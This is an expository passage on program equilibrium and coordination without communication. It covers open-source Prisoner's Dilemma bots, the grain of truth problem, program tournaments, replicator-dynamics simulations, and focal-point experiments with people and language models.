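Barasz and colleagues ignore TrollBot because it is unlikely to arise naturally, and they wonder whether this reason can be made formal. Code length alone can't formalize it, because TrollBot is as short as FairBot. In the prover language TrollBot is `if proves you D C D`, and both programs have six words. TrollBot is unlikely because hardly anyone would have a reason to submit it.

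A designer can take account of such reasons by crossing out programs that nobody should choose. If the list contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, then FairBot does at least as well as CooperateBot and TitForTatBot against every program on it, and sometimes better. PrudentBot has the same advantage over DefectBot. That leaves FairBot and PrudentBot, which cooperate with each other. If TrollBot is added to the list, only PrudentBot remains after three rounds of crossing out.

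This gives cooperation without any prior, but the result depends on which programs are on the list. If CliqueBot is added, it survives, since no other program gets 3 against it. A designer who thinks of CliqueBot therefore still has to judge how likely the other designer is to submit it, and with exactly which source code.

The forum post *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* describes the 2⁻ⁿ prior as unsatisfying on its own and suggests that a preference for simplicity could come from a hierarchy of hypotheses. Designers could likewise divide the probability among broad kinds of program first, and then among the programs of each kind. FairBot would then no longer be rated a million times less likely than CooperateBot for being five words longer.

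Suppose that with probability s the other designer has thought the matter through and submitted FairBot or PrudentBot, and that otherwise the opponent is equally likely to be CooperateBot or DefectBot. FairBot then earns 3s + 2(1 − s) and DefectBot earns s + 2.5(1 − s), so FairBot is better if s is above 1/5. Estimating s seems more sensible than counting bits, but it requires evidence about designers, which a simplicity prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

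### Designers who expect designers like themselves

The other designer also chooses based on beliefs. If both use the coin-tossing prior in the prover language, and the penalty for code length is noticeable, both submit DefectBot. Each expects about 2.5 points but gets 1. Correcting their beliefs afterwards doesn't help, since no program gets more than 1 point against DefectBot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call a set of programs and beliefs a subjective equilibrium if each designer's program is the best choice given that designer's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. In their example, two people's AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Both people get nothing if the assistants choose different slots. Each person thinks the other has probably submitted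 a program that chooses its owner's favourite slot but switches to the rival slot if the opposing program's text is "always" followed by that slot. So each submits a program that always chooses its owner's favourite slot, and the assistants fail to agree on a time.

The proposed remedy is a program that works out what both sides' default programs would do and, if the result is wasteful, switches to a better outcome that both programs name. In this game, both might name slot 3. Under fairly mild assumptions about beliefs, designers never do worse by using programs that guarantee each side at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, which is 1 here.

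Game theorists have studied a stricter requirement, that each player's prior gives a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this probability a grain of truth. In 1993, they considered players who repeat a known game forever, see each other's moves and always choose what is best given their beliefs. If these players meet the requirement, they eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium.

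The condition is hard to meet because the other players' strategies are themselves best replies to beliefs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a family of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One strategy has no set round. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, a best reply is also in the family. The players therefore end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some round on. Adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, can put the best reply outside the family.

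The grain of truth problem is to find a large family that contains the best replies to beliefs about its own members. John Nachbar, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that several natural versions of this are impossible. Leike and colleagues solved it with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that programs can consult about one another:

1. A program asks the oracle whether some program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. It may ask about itself.
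2. A program could try to cause a contradiction by asking which output it is more likely to give and then giving the other one.
3. The oracle answers that question at random, with equal chances. The program then gives each output half the time, so neither is more likely and there is no contradiction.

The resulting family contains every computable strategy and the best replies to a wide range of priors over the family, including a simplicity prior. A player can therefore favour simple opponents and still allow for opponents who reason the same way. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, and they supply the proof.

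However, all the players must use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they differ in what they make the players believe about each other. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify assuming a shared oracle, though they suggest that the assumption might suit members of a common culture. Designers who cannot communicate would also have to agree on an oracle.

The theorem also does not guarantee cooperation. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium too, so the outcome depends on the priors and on chance. And if the players do not know the game, a bad prior can keep them from reaching any equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two players who each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails,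 and the second always shows heads. The second wins only a third of the time and could win every time, but it never experiments because its prior leads it to expect disaster if it does.

### The chance that the opponent is a copy

A player's initial beliefs may include some chance that the other player is identical. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. In one example, an agent assigns probability α to the other agent being an exact copy of itself, and otherwise treats that agent as an independent draw from the same prior. The agents cannot read each other's code, and they follow evidential decision theory, so each treats its own choice as evidence of what a copy will do.

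With the payoffs used here, cooperating instead of defecting gains 2 points if the other agent is a copy and loses 1 if it is independent, so in a single game the agent should cooperate if α is above 1/3.

Over many rounds, a smaller α can be enough for cooperation. The agents are copies, so they start by defecting together. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn agent would have defected in every round so far. A pair of copies produces this history with probability m, and two independent agents produce it with probability m². Each round of matching moves that lowers m makes it more plausible that the opponent is a copy, and the agents switch to cooperation once α exceeds m/(2 + m). If m never falls far enough, they defect forever. For α = 0.1, m must fall below about 0.22. Meulemans and colleagues' paper has a stricter threshold, m/(1 + m).

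Under a simplicity prior, α depends on how many bits it takes to specify "the same again" compared with "a new draw". If both take one bit, α is 1/2 and the agent cooperates in a single game. If "the same again" takes two bits and the remaining weight goes to a new draw, α is 1/4 and the agent defects. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours a large α, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones. This is true for any particular pair, but there are many different agents the other could be, and their weights add up.

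### Picking the simplest scheme

Simplicity may be more useful for choosing among ways to cooperate than for predicting whether the opponent will cooperate. In a game discussed on a forum, two players each choose A or B. They do well only if they choose differently, and whoever chose A gets the larger share. Programs that read each other's code can share this advantage fairly if each includes a random number in its code and they use the two numbers to decide who gets A. But there are many ways to turn two numbers into a decision, and programs that use different ways may both choose A.

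One participant concluded that designers need a prior over opponents to narrow down the possible schemes, probably "pick the simplest", and should then choose at random among any that remain. Designers do better to narrow the options before randomising. Suppose the schemes have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, in order of increasing complexity. If both designers draw at random using these weights, they match only a third of the time. A designer who always picks the simplest scheme matches a random drawer half the time, and two designers who both do so always match. Even a slight belief that the other favours the simplest scheme is therefore a reason to pick it, and each designer can expect the other to see this.

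Random choice is useful only when schemes are equally simple. For example, giving A to the program with the larger number is as simple as giving it to the one with the smaller number, and the two rules always disagree when the numbers differ. If two designers each toss a coin to choose between these rules, they choose the same one half the time.

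## Program tournaments and simulated populations

Which program a designer should submit depends on what others are likely to submit. Three online tournaments give some evidence about this, because people wrote the programs separately and then played them against one another. Computer simulations show which programs would spread through a population, given a starting list that somebody has chosen.

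### A single round between 21 programs

In 2013 Alex Mennen's announcement *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* invited readers of the online forum LessWrong to submit a function written in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each function received its opponent's source code, which it could search or run, and played one round against every other entry, but not against a copy of itself. The sample entry in the announcement was a TitForTatBot.

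*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports that the top three of the 21 entries all ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected about 80% of the time and scored 39 points.

Luck played a large part in the tournament's results. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, Sy's program came third with an average of 35.0, behind programs by Quinn (37.1) and selbram (36.2).

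Quinn's program cooperated with the three CooperateBots. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that an opponent that simulated it more than once would run out of time and score nothing. The delay gained Quinn no points, but it lowered rivals' scores, which helps a player who wants to finish first. A tournament that rewards rank therefore differs slightly from a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players care only about their own payoffs.

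selbram did hope for cooperation. The program was a MimicBot, which simulates its opponent and copies the result, with an added check meant to make it defect against programs that do not really simulate anyone. selbram had expected many more MimicBots and much more mutual cooperation. In the tournament the program never cooperated at all. HonoreDB's entry, which tested its opponent against a disguised DefectBot and then also acted as a MimicBot, cooperated with selbram's program and was exploited. So even two designers who both thought of copying the opponent did not end up with compatible programs.

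In an unused plan, one participant mentioned a "mimicbot with small epsilon". This is essentially grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld published five years later. Copying does not score well in a field like this one. If an opponent cooperates with probability q regardless of the code it reads, a copier also cooperates with probability q. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, the copier has an expected score of 1 + 2q, while DefectBot has 1 + 3q. Against a program that tosses a fair coin, the copier averages 2 points and DefectBot averages 2.5.

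Some entrants tried to recognise friendly programs by their text. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld recalls that a number of programs looked for particular words, and he calls the result "a little bit nonsense". The entry that finished last cooperated with selbram's program because the code contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with DefectBot, because DefectBot's code contains none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". Another entrant wrote a program to recognise copies of itself, but this earned nothing because no program played against its own copy. After the results came out, this entrant asked future competitors to put the word "LightninRoy" in their code.

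Before the tournament, one participant had proposed a more careful scheme. All programs would begin with the same 117 characters, which would make them cooperate with any opponent that began the same way. Designers could write whatever they liked after that. They would have to agree only on this short opening, rather than on the whole program as with CliqueBot, but they would still have to agree on it exactly.

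Entrants agreed most clearly on CooperateBot, which three people submitted. Two others wrote programs that tossed a fair coin. These designers may have chosen their programs because the code was short, but none of these programs respond to the opponent. One commenter thought the designers who tried hardest had focused on opponents who were also trying hard, so their programs handled the simple ones badly.

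### Programs that simulate each other

The entrants in the 2014 tournament argued about whether simulation creates a focal point, and they had better results to draw on. Eleven programs took part. Each played all the others in 100-round matches, then the lower scorers dropped out and the rest played again. The organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times.

CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot tied for first place in 963 of these runs. Their designers had written them separately, with different code, but all three used simulation to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. In the final they cooperated with each other in every round. A program called TatForTit won another 32 runs by defecting near the end of its matches with DavidMonRoBot.

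In a later test by the organiser, eight of the eleven programs also cooperated throughout with a copy of themselves. One entrant had used this kind of self-cooperation as a core test while writing the program, much as a superrational designer would.

Programs that punish defection could still fail to cooperate with each other. SimpleTFTseerBot simulated the last round in advance, but when it reached that round it cooperated without simulating anything. DavidMonRoBot treated this as a sign that its opponent would not punish defection, so it was set to defect in the last round. SimpleTFTseerBot's simulation showed this defection in round 1, and it defected immediately. Both programs then defected for the rest of the match and scored about 100 points each, instead of the 300 they would have scored by cooperating throughout.

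Of the tournaments, this is the most encouraging for designers who cannot talk to each other, because three designers used a similar idea and produced compatible programs. But repeated play supports cooperation even when programs cannot see each other's code, because a program can punish a defection in a later round, so the tournament cannot show how much of the cooperation came from simulation.

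### Two hundred and forty characters of JavaScript

Isaac King later ran a contest called *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* on the prediction market site Manifold. Entrants submitted JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Each program received its opponent's source code, the history of the match, a function for simulating other programs, and the opponent's ID number, which King assigned in order of submission. Each match lasted between 1 and 100 games, and every program also played itself. In each game, both players got 2 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the other player got 0. A program's score for a match was its average points per game.

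Although the programs were short, 20 of the 62 that King received never competed. Most of these had coding errors or changed variables they should not have changed. One failed while trying to simulate another entry.

If all 42 remaining programs had always cooperated, each would have scored 84 points. The actual average was 59.5. CooperateBot came last with 42 points, DefectBot scored 57, and tit for tat scored 66. Only the winner, by an entrant called Multicore, beat 84, scoring 85.

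Multicore's program simulated its opponent's current move and the opponent's next two moves if Multicore's program defected twice. If the opponent would cooperate now and then defect twice in response, the program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. It therefore cooperated with programs that punish defection and exploited CooperateBot, much as PrudentBot does. Multicore also had to fit a separate simulator into the 240 characters, because some opponents could detect King's simulation function and behave differently inside it.

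The programs that relied on the opponent's text were easy to fool. Entry 9 cooperated if the opponent's code contained `r = 1`, the instruction to cooperate. Entries 14 and 15 both cooperated until the opponent defected, and then defected for the rest of the match:

```
14:  r = h.every((r) => r.o);
15:  r = 1 && h.every((r) => r.o);
```

The added `1 &&` has no effect on how entry 15 plays, but it puts the required text into the code, so entry 9 cooperated with entry 15 and not with entry 14. Entry 16 also began with `r = 1;`, but a second instruction overrode this and made it defect against entry 9. Daniel Filan, who took third place, says in the AXRP interview that cooperating with a string that would mean cooperation on its own "doesn't actually quite make sense". He still thought simple text checks were better than nothing for designers who could not write a good simulator.

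Entry 5 cooperated if its opponent's code had more than 15 characters and defected otherwise, so it defected against both the plain DefectBot, `r = 0;`, and the plain CooperateBot, `r = 1;`. Another entrant submitted a DefectBot followed by a timer that did nothing, which made the code long enough for Entry 5 to cooperate with it. This program scored 61, four points more than the plain DefectBot.

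The programs in second, third and fourth place had fixed responses to particular opponents. This worked because entrants had to publish all but one of their submissions, so later designers could read many of the programs they would face. A few programs also cooperated only with chosen IDs to help one competitor, although Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without it.

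All three tournaments had few entrants, who mostly took part for fun and read the same kind of website. The tournaments show which mistakes designers make and which programs can survive them, but they are a poor guide to how often firms with something at stake would submit each program.

### Eight programs in equilibrium

Duclaux and colleagues avoided coding errors by working from proved match outcomes. Their main list has eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, FairBot, CupodBot, OBot, DBot and EBot. The last three come from the 2013 tournament. DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot. EBot cooperates only if its opponent both defects against DefectBot and cooperates with either CooperateBot or a program that copies its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues use payoffs that are each one point lower than those in earlier sections. The difference doesn't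 affect the results, and the figures below add the point back.

Designers may also choose among the programs at random, with fixed probabilities. The equilibria then form continuous sets, which can be described by listing their corners, called extreme equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues found 21 of these, in three groups. Within a group, any mixture listed for one designer forms an equilibrium with any mixture listed for the other.

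| Group | Mixtures | Extreme equilibria | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | FairBot; ⅔ CooperateBot and ⅓ FairBot; ⅔ TitForTatBot and ⅓ FairBot; ⅔ CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 FairBot | 16 | 3 |
| Partial cooperation | ½ CooperateBot, ⅓ OBot and 1/6 EBot | 1 | 2.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot; ⅔ DefectBot and ⅓ OBot | 4 | 1 |

FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each designer submits it with probability at least 1/9. This bound follows from the payoffs. Suppose a designer submits CooperateBot with probability c, FairBot with probability f, and TitForTatBot otherwise.

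1. The other designer can get 1 + 3c by switching to DefectBot. For this to be no more than 3, c can be at most 2/3.
2. OBot gets 3 from CooperateBot, 4 from TitForTatBot and 1 from FairBot, for an average of 4 − c − 3f. For this to be no more than 3, f must be at least (1 − c)/3.
3. The lower limit on f is smallest when c is 2/3, and it is then 1/9.

FairBot is needed here because it is the only program on the list that both cooperates with its own copy and cannot be exploited. CIMCIC, which is not on the list, has the same two properties, so two designers who could also choose CIMCIC would not need FairBot.

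### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Replicator dynamics is a standard model of how a population changes when successful strategies spread. Programs meet at random, and each one's share of the population grows or shrinks according to how its average payoff compares with everyone's. If xᵢ is the share of program i, pᵢ is its average payoff and p̄ is the average for the whole population, then

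rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ(pᵢ − p̄).

For example, suppose a population is 50% CooperateBot, 30% DefectBot and 20% FairBot. CooperateBot averages 2.1 points, DefectBot 2.5 and FairBot 2.4, and the population average is 2.28. DefectBot grows fastest at first, FairBot also grows, and CooperateBot shrinks. FairBot always earns more than CooperateBot while any DefectBots remain, so the ratio of FairBots to CooperateBots keeps rising. Once there are more than half as many FairBots as CooperateBots, FairBot also earns more than DefectBot, and the DefectBots die out. After that, FairBot and CooperateBot both earn 3 and their shares stop changing.

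Duclaux and colleagues started 1,000 populations from random mixtures of their eight programs. Every population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. FairBot survived in all of them, with a final share of at least 15%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived in 955 populations, and FairBot survived alone in only eight.

The other two survivors depend on FairBot for protection, since DefectBot, DBot and EBot exploit CooperateBot, and OBot exploits TitForTatBot. The model has no randomness, so the three cooperators' shares stay fixed once the exploiters are gone. In a real population the shares could drift, and DefectBot could return if CooperateBot's share passed two-thirds.

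A small penalty for proof search can make CooperateBot part of the equilibrium. An unpublished calculation on LessWrong gives a mixture of this kind that also includes PrudentBot. Suppose a player loses 0.03 points for running FairBot and 0.06 for running PrudentBot. In a population of 96% FairBot, 3% CooperateBot and 1% PrudentBot, all three then score 2.97, and DefectBot would score only 1.09. Adding CooperateBots would raise PrudentBot's score, and adding PrudentBots would lower CooperateBot's. Under replicator dynamics, however, a population that starts near this mixture slowly spirals away from it.

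### Other lists of programs

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other lists of programs. Leaving out CupodBot made no difference. Adding two programs that each single out one opponent made cooperation slightly less certain. One of these, DupocTrollBot, defects only against FairBot's exact text and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot, so DefectBot scores 4 against it and FairBot scores 1. With this ten-program list, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation, and 23 of the 1,000 were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

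When Duclaux and colleagues added CIMCIC and its mirror image, which swaps cooperation and defection, every population cooperated again. CIMCIC takes the same action as FairBot against all eight original programs, but DupocTrollBot does not recognise its text. A program that becomes a focal point is easy for programs like DupocTrollBot to target, so designers may be safer with several compatible programs than with a single well-known one.

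The results also depend a little on the unsolved question about proof lengths, which affects FairBot's matches with DBot and EBot. The figures so far assume FairBot cannot find the proofs it needs in those matches. If it can, 95.9% of the populations with the original eight programs reach full cooperation.

These checks cover only programs that the researchers chose, starting from mixtures in which every program was equally likely to be common. None of the four lists includes CliqueBot, so the case that worries designers most, a population of many incompatible CliqueBots, never arose.

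### Programs that know less about each other

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. Instead of the opponent's source code, each program gets a probability for every program on the list, with higher probabilities for those that resemble the actual opponent. In one version, programs resemble each other if they act alike against most of the list, and in the other, if their code has a similar structure.

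A program then works out what it would do against each possible opponent. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its level of caution. FairBot, for instance, cooperates with three of the eight programs. If all eight seem equally likely, the total is 3/8, and FairBot defects if α is higher.

Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is three bits. A transparency of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits on average, about as much as a choice among three programs. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

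| Caution (α) | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled among four programs and both players cooperated only about a fifth of the time. Whether there is a single threshold also depends on the question about proof lengths. If FairBot can find the disputed proofs, cooperation appears at some low levels of transparency, disappears, and returns at higher ones.

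Programs can therefore cooperate without identifying their opponent exactly, provided they do not require certainty. The most cautious designers, who set α to 1, need full access to the opponent's code. All the programs in each simulation had the same level of caution, but designers working separately would each have to choose their own.

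## Experiments on choosing alike without communication

Laboratory experiments on focal points ask people only to give the same answer as a stranger, so the results don't depend on coding errors or an unlucky set of opponents, as tournament results can. The answers are words or objects instead of programs, but the experiments measure how often people match and what causes mismatches.

### Measuring agreement

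Researchers report the result as a coordination index, which is the probability that two random participants gave the same answer. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

c = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the options. Schelling's 36 heads and 6 tails give an index of 0.75.

People are more likely to match by chance when a question has few options. To compare questions with different numbers of options, some researchers multiply c by m, the number of options. This normalised index averages 1 when people pick at random and equals m when everyone agrees. In Schelling's example it is 1.5 out of a possible 2.

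For two designers whose programs cooperate only if they match, an index of c means an expected payoff of 1 + 2c.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested questions like Schelling's in the laboratory. When people had to give a boy's name or a car manufacturer, the most popular answers were John and Ford. But popular answers alone don't show that people are coordinating, because two people who both like Fords will match without thinking about each other.

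Bardsley and colleagues separated taste from coordination with three instructions. Participants told to "pick" simply chose an answer. Those told to "guess" tried to name the answer a randomly assigned partner would choose. Those told to "coordinate" tried to give the same answer as a partner who was trying to do the same. About 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham took part, with 14 questions in each city.

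The normalised index averaged 1.12 for picking, 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating in Amsterdam, and 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18 in Nottingham. So people's own tastes hardly agreed, and most of the matching came from people trying to match. The options in one Nottingham question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Answers were spread over the whole list when people picked, but most people chose Saturday night when they had to guess or coordinate.

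Even so, with five options an index of 2.18 means that two people match only 44% of the time.

### Language models on the same questions

Aharon and colleagues gave these questions to more than 20 language models. In the guessing and coordinating tasks, they told each model that its partner was another language model. They ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the options. Their main comparison pools seven models released in 2024 and 2025, from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss families.

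The pooled models agreed more than people did when picking. Their lead narrowed when they had to guess or coordinate, and in Nottingham, people did clearly better at both. The table shows the normalised index for people and for the larger Llama and Qwen models, with each family analysed separately.

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam:** people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
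| Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham:** people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

Models from one family agree more than models from different families, because their answers are less varied. They agree nearly as much when they are only picking an answer as when they are told to coordinate. The instruction to coordinate raises the index by 0.73 and 0.98 for people, but only by 0.15 to 0.29 for the models. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared habits, which is less surprising in repeated runs of a few related models than it would be among strangers.

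One such habit is choosing the first option. Models often explained this choice by saying that another model would probably do the same. This reasoning works only if both see the options in the same order. With three orders, two runs share an order about a third of the time. If a model always took the first of five options, two runs would match whenever they shared an order and one time in five otherwise, or about 47% of the time overall. If the averages pool all three orders, this habit alone would give a normalised index of 2.3, which is close to the best scores in the table. The habit would help two designers only if they had the same library, numbered in the same order.

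Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes made results worse. The larger model often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option anyway. Models could also find reasons few people would think of. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 when guessing, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the larger GPT-oss model had to answer as someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league.

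Telling the models about their partner's culture was the most effective change. The prompt said that the model and its human partner were both from Nottingham, or both from Amsterdam, and asked for the option they would like as people from that place. In the coordination task, this raised the Llama models' scores to 2.66 for Nottingham and 2.59 for Amsterdam, and the Qwen models' scores to 2.31 and 2.80. On the question about times of the week, the models given this prompt chose Saturday night almost every time, for an index of 4.74 out of 5.

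Telling models to look for the most distinctive option had little effect overall, but their answers show why agreement within a group can be misleading. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who had to coordinate chose Florida, with an index of 2.88. The models given this instruction nearly always chose Ontario, the only option in Canada, with an index of 2.86. Each group agreed about equally well internally, but a person and a model would usually have chosen differently. Another question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People chose money, while these models tended to choose "nothing".

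Aharon and colleagues also measured agreement in a mixed group of people and the larger GPT-oss model. In the coordination task, the mixed group's index was lower than that of people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The cultural prompt reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49. Designers should therefore test a choice against the kinds of designer they expect to meet, since agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence of agreement with anyone else.

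The study also includes GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but its detailed analysis covers the older open-weight models, which are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may be better at judging what a partner will find obvious.

### When there is no list

These questions all came with a short list of answers, whereas a designer can submit any program. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, tested whether a list helps. They asked 100 students at the University of East Anglia to pick the same item as a stranger in each of 16 categories, such as fruits, metals and supermarkets. For half the categories each student saw five options, and for the other half they could write anything.

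The researchers expected the lists to help, because a shorter list leaves fewer ways to mismatch, but students matched 40.9% of the time with a list and 44.7% without one. At these rates, two designers with incompatible programs would score 1.82 points with a list and 1.89 without. The effect varied by category. Without a list, 85% of pairs matched on a sport, nearly always football, compared with 65% with a list. For metals, a list raised the rate from 24% to 57%, with gold as the favourite. Numbers were the hardest category without a list, at 18%, although the most popular answer was 1, as in Schelling's trial.

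The lists contained the five most popular answers from a pilot study, so they may have reminded students of the strongest alternatives to the obvious choice. A list of random answers might have helped more.

In a second experiment, with 198 other students, the researchers studied the rules people might use to find an obvious answer. They asked some students to apply a rule, such as naming the best-known item, and others to guess what someone else had named. The table shows how often two of the guessers would have matched.

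| Rule | Five options | No list |
|---|---|---|
| The best known | 58% | 47% |
| The most frequently mentioned | 51% | 41% |
| The other person's favourite | 37% | 32% |
| The odd one out | 51% | 10% |

Picking the odd one out fails when people start from different lists, because which option is odd depends on the others they have in mind. The same problem arises when designers choose programs, since FairBot's place on the list of modal agents helps only those who are thinking of that list. Designers without a shared list would probably do better to look for the best-known program.

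None of these experiments asked anyone to choose a program or a protocol, and match rates would probably be lower if they did. Almost every student in Norwich knew football and Tesco, but many capable programmers have never heard of FairBot. Suppose each designer has a 50% chance of knowing the published programs, and two who know them match 45% of the time. If we ignore lucky guesses, any two designers would then match only 11% of the time, and each would score about 1.2 points on average.

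The students' answers could also match without having the same wording. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues counted "football" and "soccer" as the same answer, and likewise "sofa" and "couch". They paid students only for questions that came with a list of answers, to avoid disputes over whether two differently worded answers matched. Two designers who both think of FairBot can also write it differently and their programs will still cooperate, whereas two CliqueBots cooperate only if their code is identical.

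### When one side gets slightly more

In all these experiments, matching paid the same whichever answer the players chose. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that salient labels lose much of their effect when the payoffs differ even slightly.

The *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”* includes instructions for a game in which two players choose between two Chicago skyscrapers, the Sears Tower and the less famous AT&T Building across the street. In one version, each player gets $100 if they choose the same building. In the other, player 1 gets $100 and player 2 gets $110 if both choose the Sears Tower, and these amounts are reversed if both choose the AT&T Building.

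In a simpler game, two players each chose the letter X or Y. When any match paid each player $5, people often coordinated on X. In another version, a match on X paid player 1 $5 and player 2 $5.10, and a match on Y paid the reverse. People then matched less than half the time, which is worse than if they had chosen at random.

van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, investigated the reason with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. The students played in teams of two, and each wrote a message to persuade their teammate before seeing the teammate's own message. Match rates in the X and Y games were similar to those in the original study. When payoffs were equal, students often argued from the labels, and one proposed X "because it is in first place". When payoffs were unequal, most began by assuming that the other team would want its own larger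 payoff.

This kind of reasoning leads to mismatches. In the game with $5 and $5.10, player 1 prefers Y and player 2 prefers X.

1. If both choose their own favourite, player 1 chooses Y and player 2 chooses X, so they miss.
2. If both expect this and give way, player 1 chooses X and player 2 chooses Y, so they miss again.
3. If both expect the other to give way, they return to their own favourites and miss once more.

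The two players match only if one takes an odd number of such steps and the other an even number, where choosing one's own favourite counts as zero steps. If a share s of players takes an odd number, the probability of a match is 2s(1 − s), which is at most 1/2. Players who reason identically always fail to match, just as Howard's programs P and Q cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves.

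Higher stakes do not seem to solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people more likely to choose the salient label when both players would get the same amount, but did not change match rates when the amounts differed.

Some clues help players coordinate even when their interests conflict. Aharon and colleagues analysed the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players on a board each assign several disks to themselves or to the other player. If they agree about a disk, its new owner gets its value; otherwise both lose 20% of that value. Human pairs scored a combined 51.5 points over all the games, whereas two players who each claimed every disk would have scored −41.6. The total rose to 60.8 when the researchers replaced one player with a language model, and to 65.6 when that player instead followed a rule of assigning each disk to the nearer player.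 Both players can see where each disk lies, and its position favours different players for different disks.

These results suggest that program designers risk losing by adding even a small advantage for their own side. Suppose a designer changes a program so that a match pays that designer 3.06 instead of 3. The change is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a match by less than 3% of its original value. If the other designer does the same for their own side, the two face a game like the one with $5 and $5.10, and the chance of a match may fall much further. If a program gives both designers 3, neither has a favourite, so they can still rely on whichever version is more prominent.

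In the experiments with X and Y, each player preferred a different option, so they are weaker evidence about a case where the only prominent program favours one side. A designer on the other side may still accept a smaller gain to avoid a mismatch, just as Schelling's parachutist would rather walk farther than miss the meeting.

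## Published designs and shared training data

Two designers can match on FairBot only if both have heard of it, and many programmers haven't. Once a design is published under a name, designers can look it up and expect others to find the same description. A language model that writes programs may not need to look it up, because its training data may include the papers and code libraries that describe the design.

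### What a name is worth

The Axelrod library is a public collection of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, written in Python. Researchers took 239 strategies from it for a study described below. The shortest has 23 lines of code and the longest has 278, but a designer who has the list of all 239 can name any of them in 8 bits, since 2⁸ is 256. The strategies therefore have about the same conditional description length, which is the length of a program's description given a shared text.

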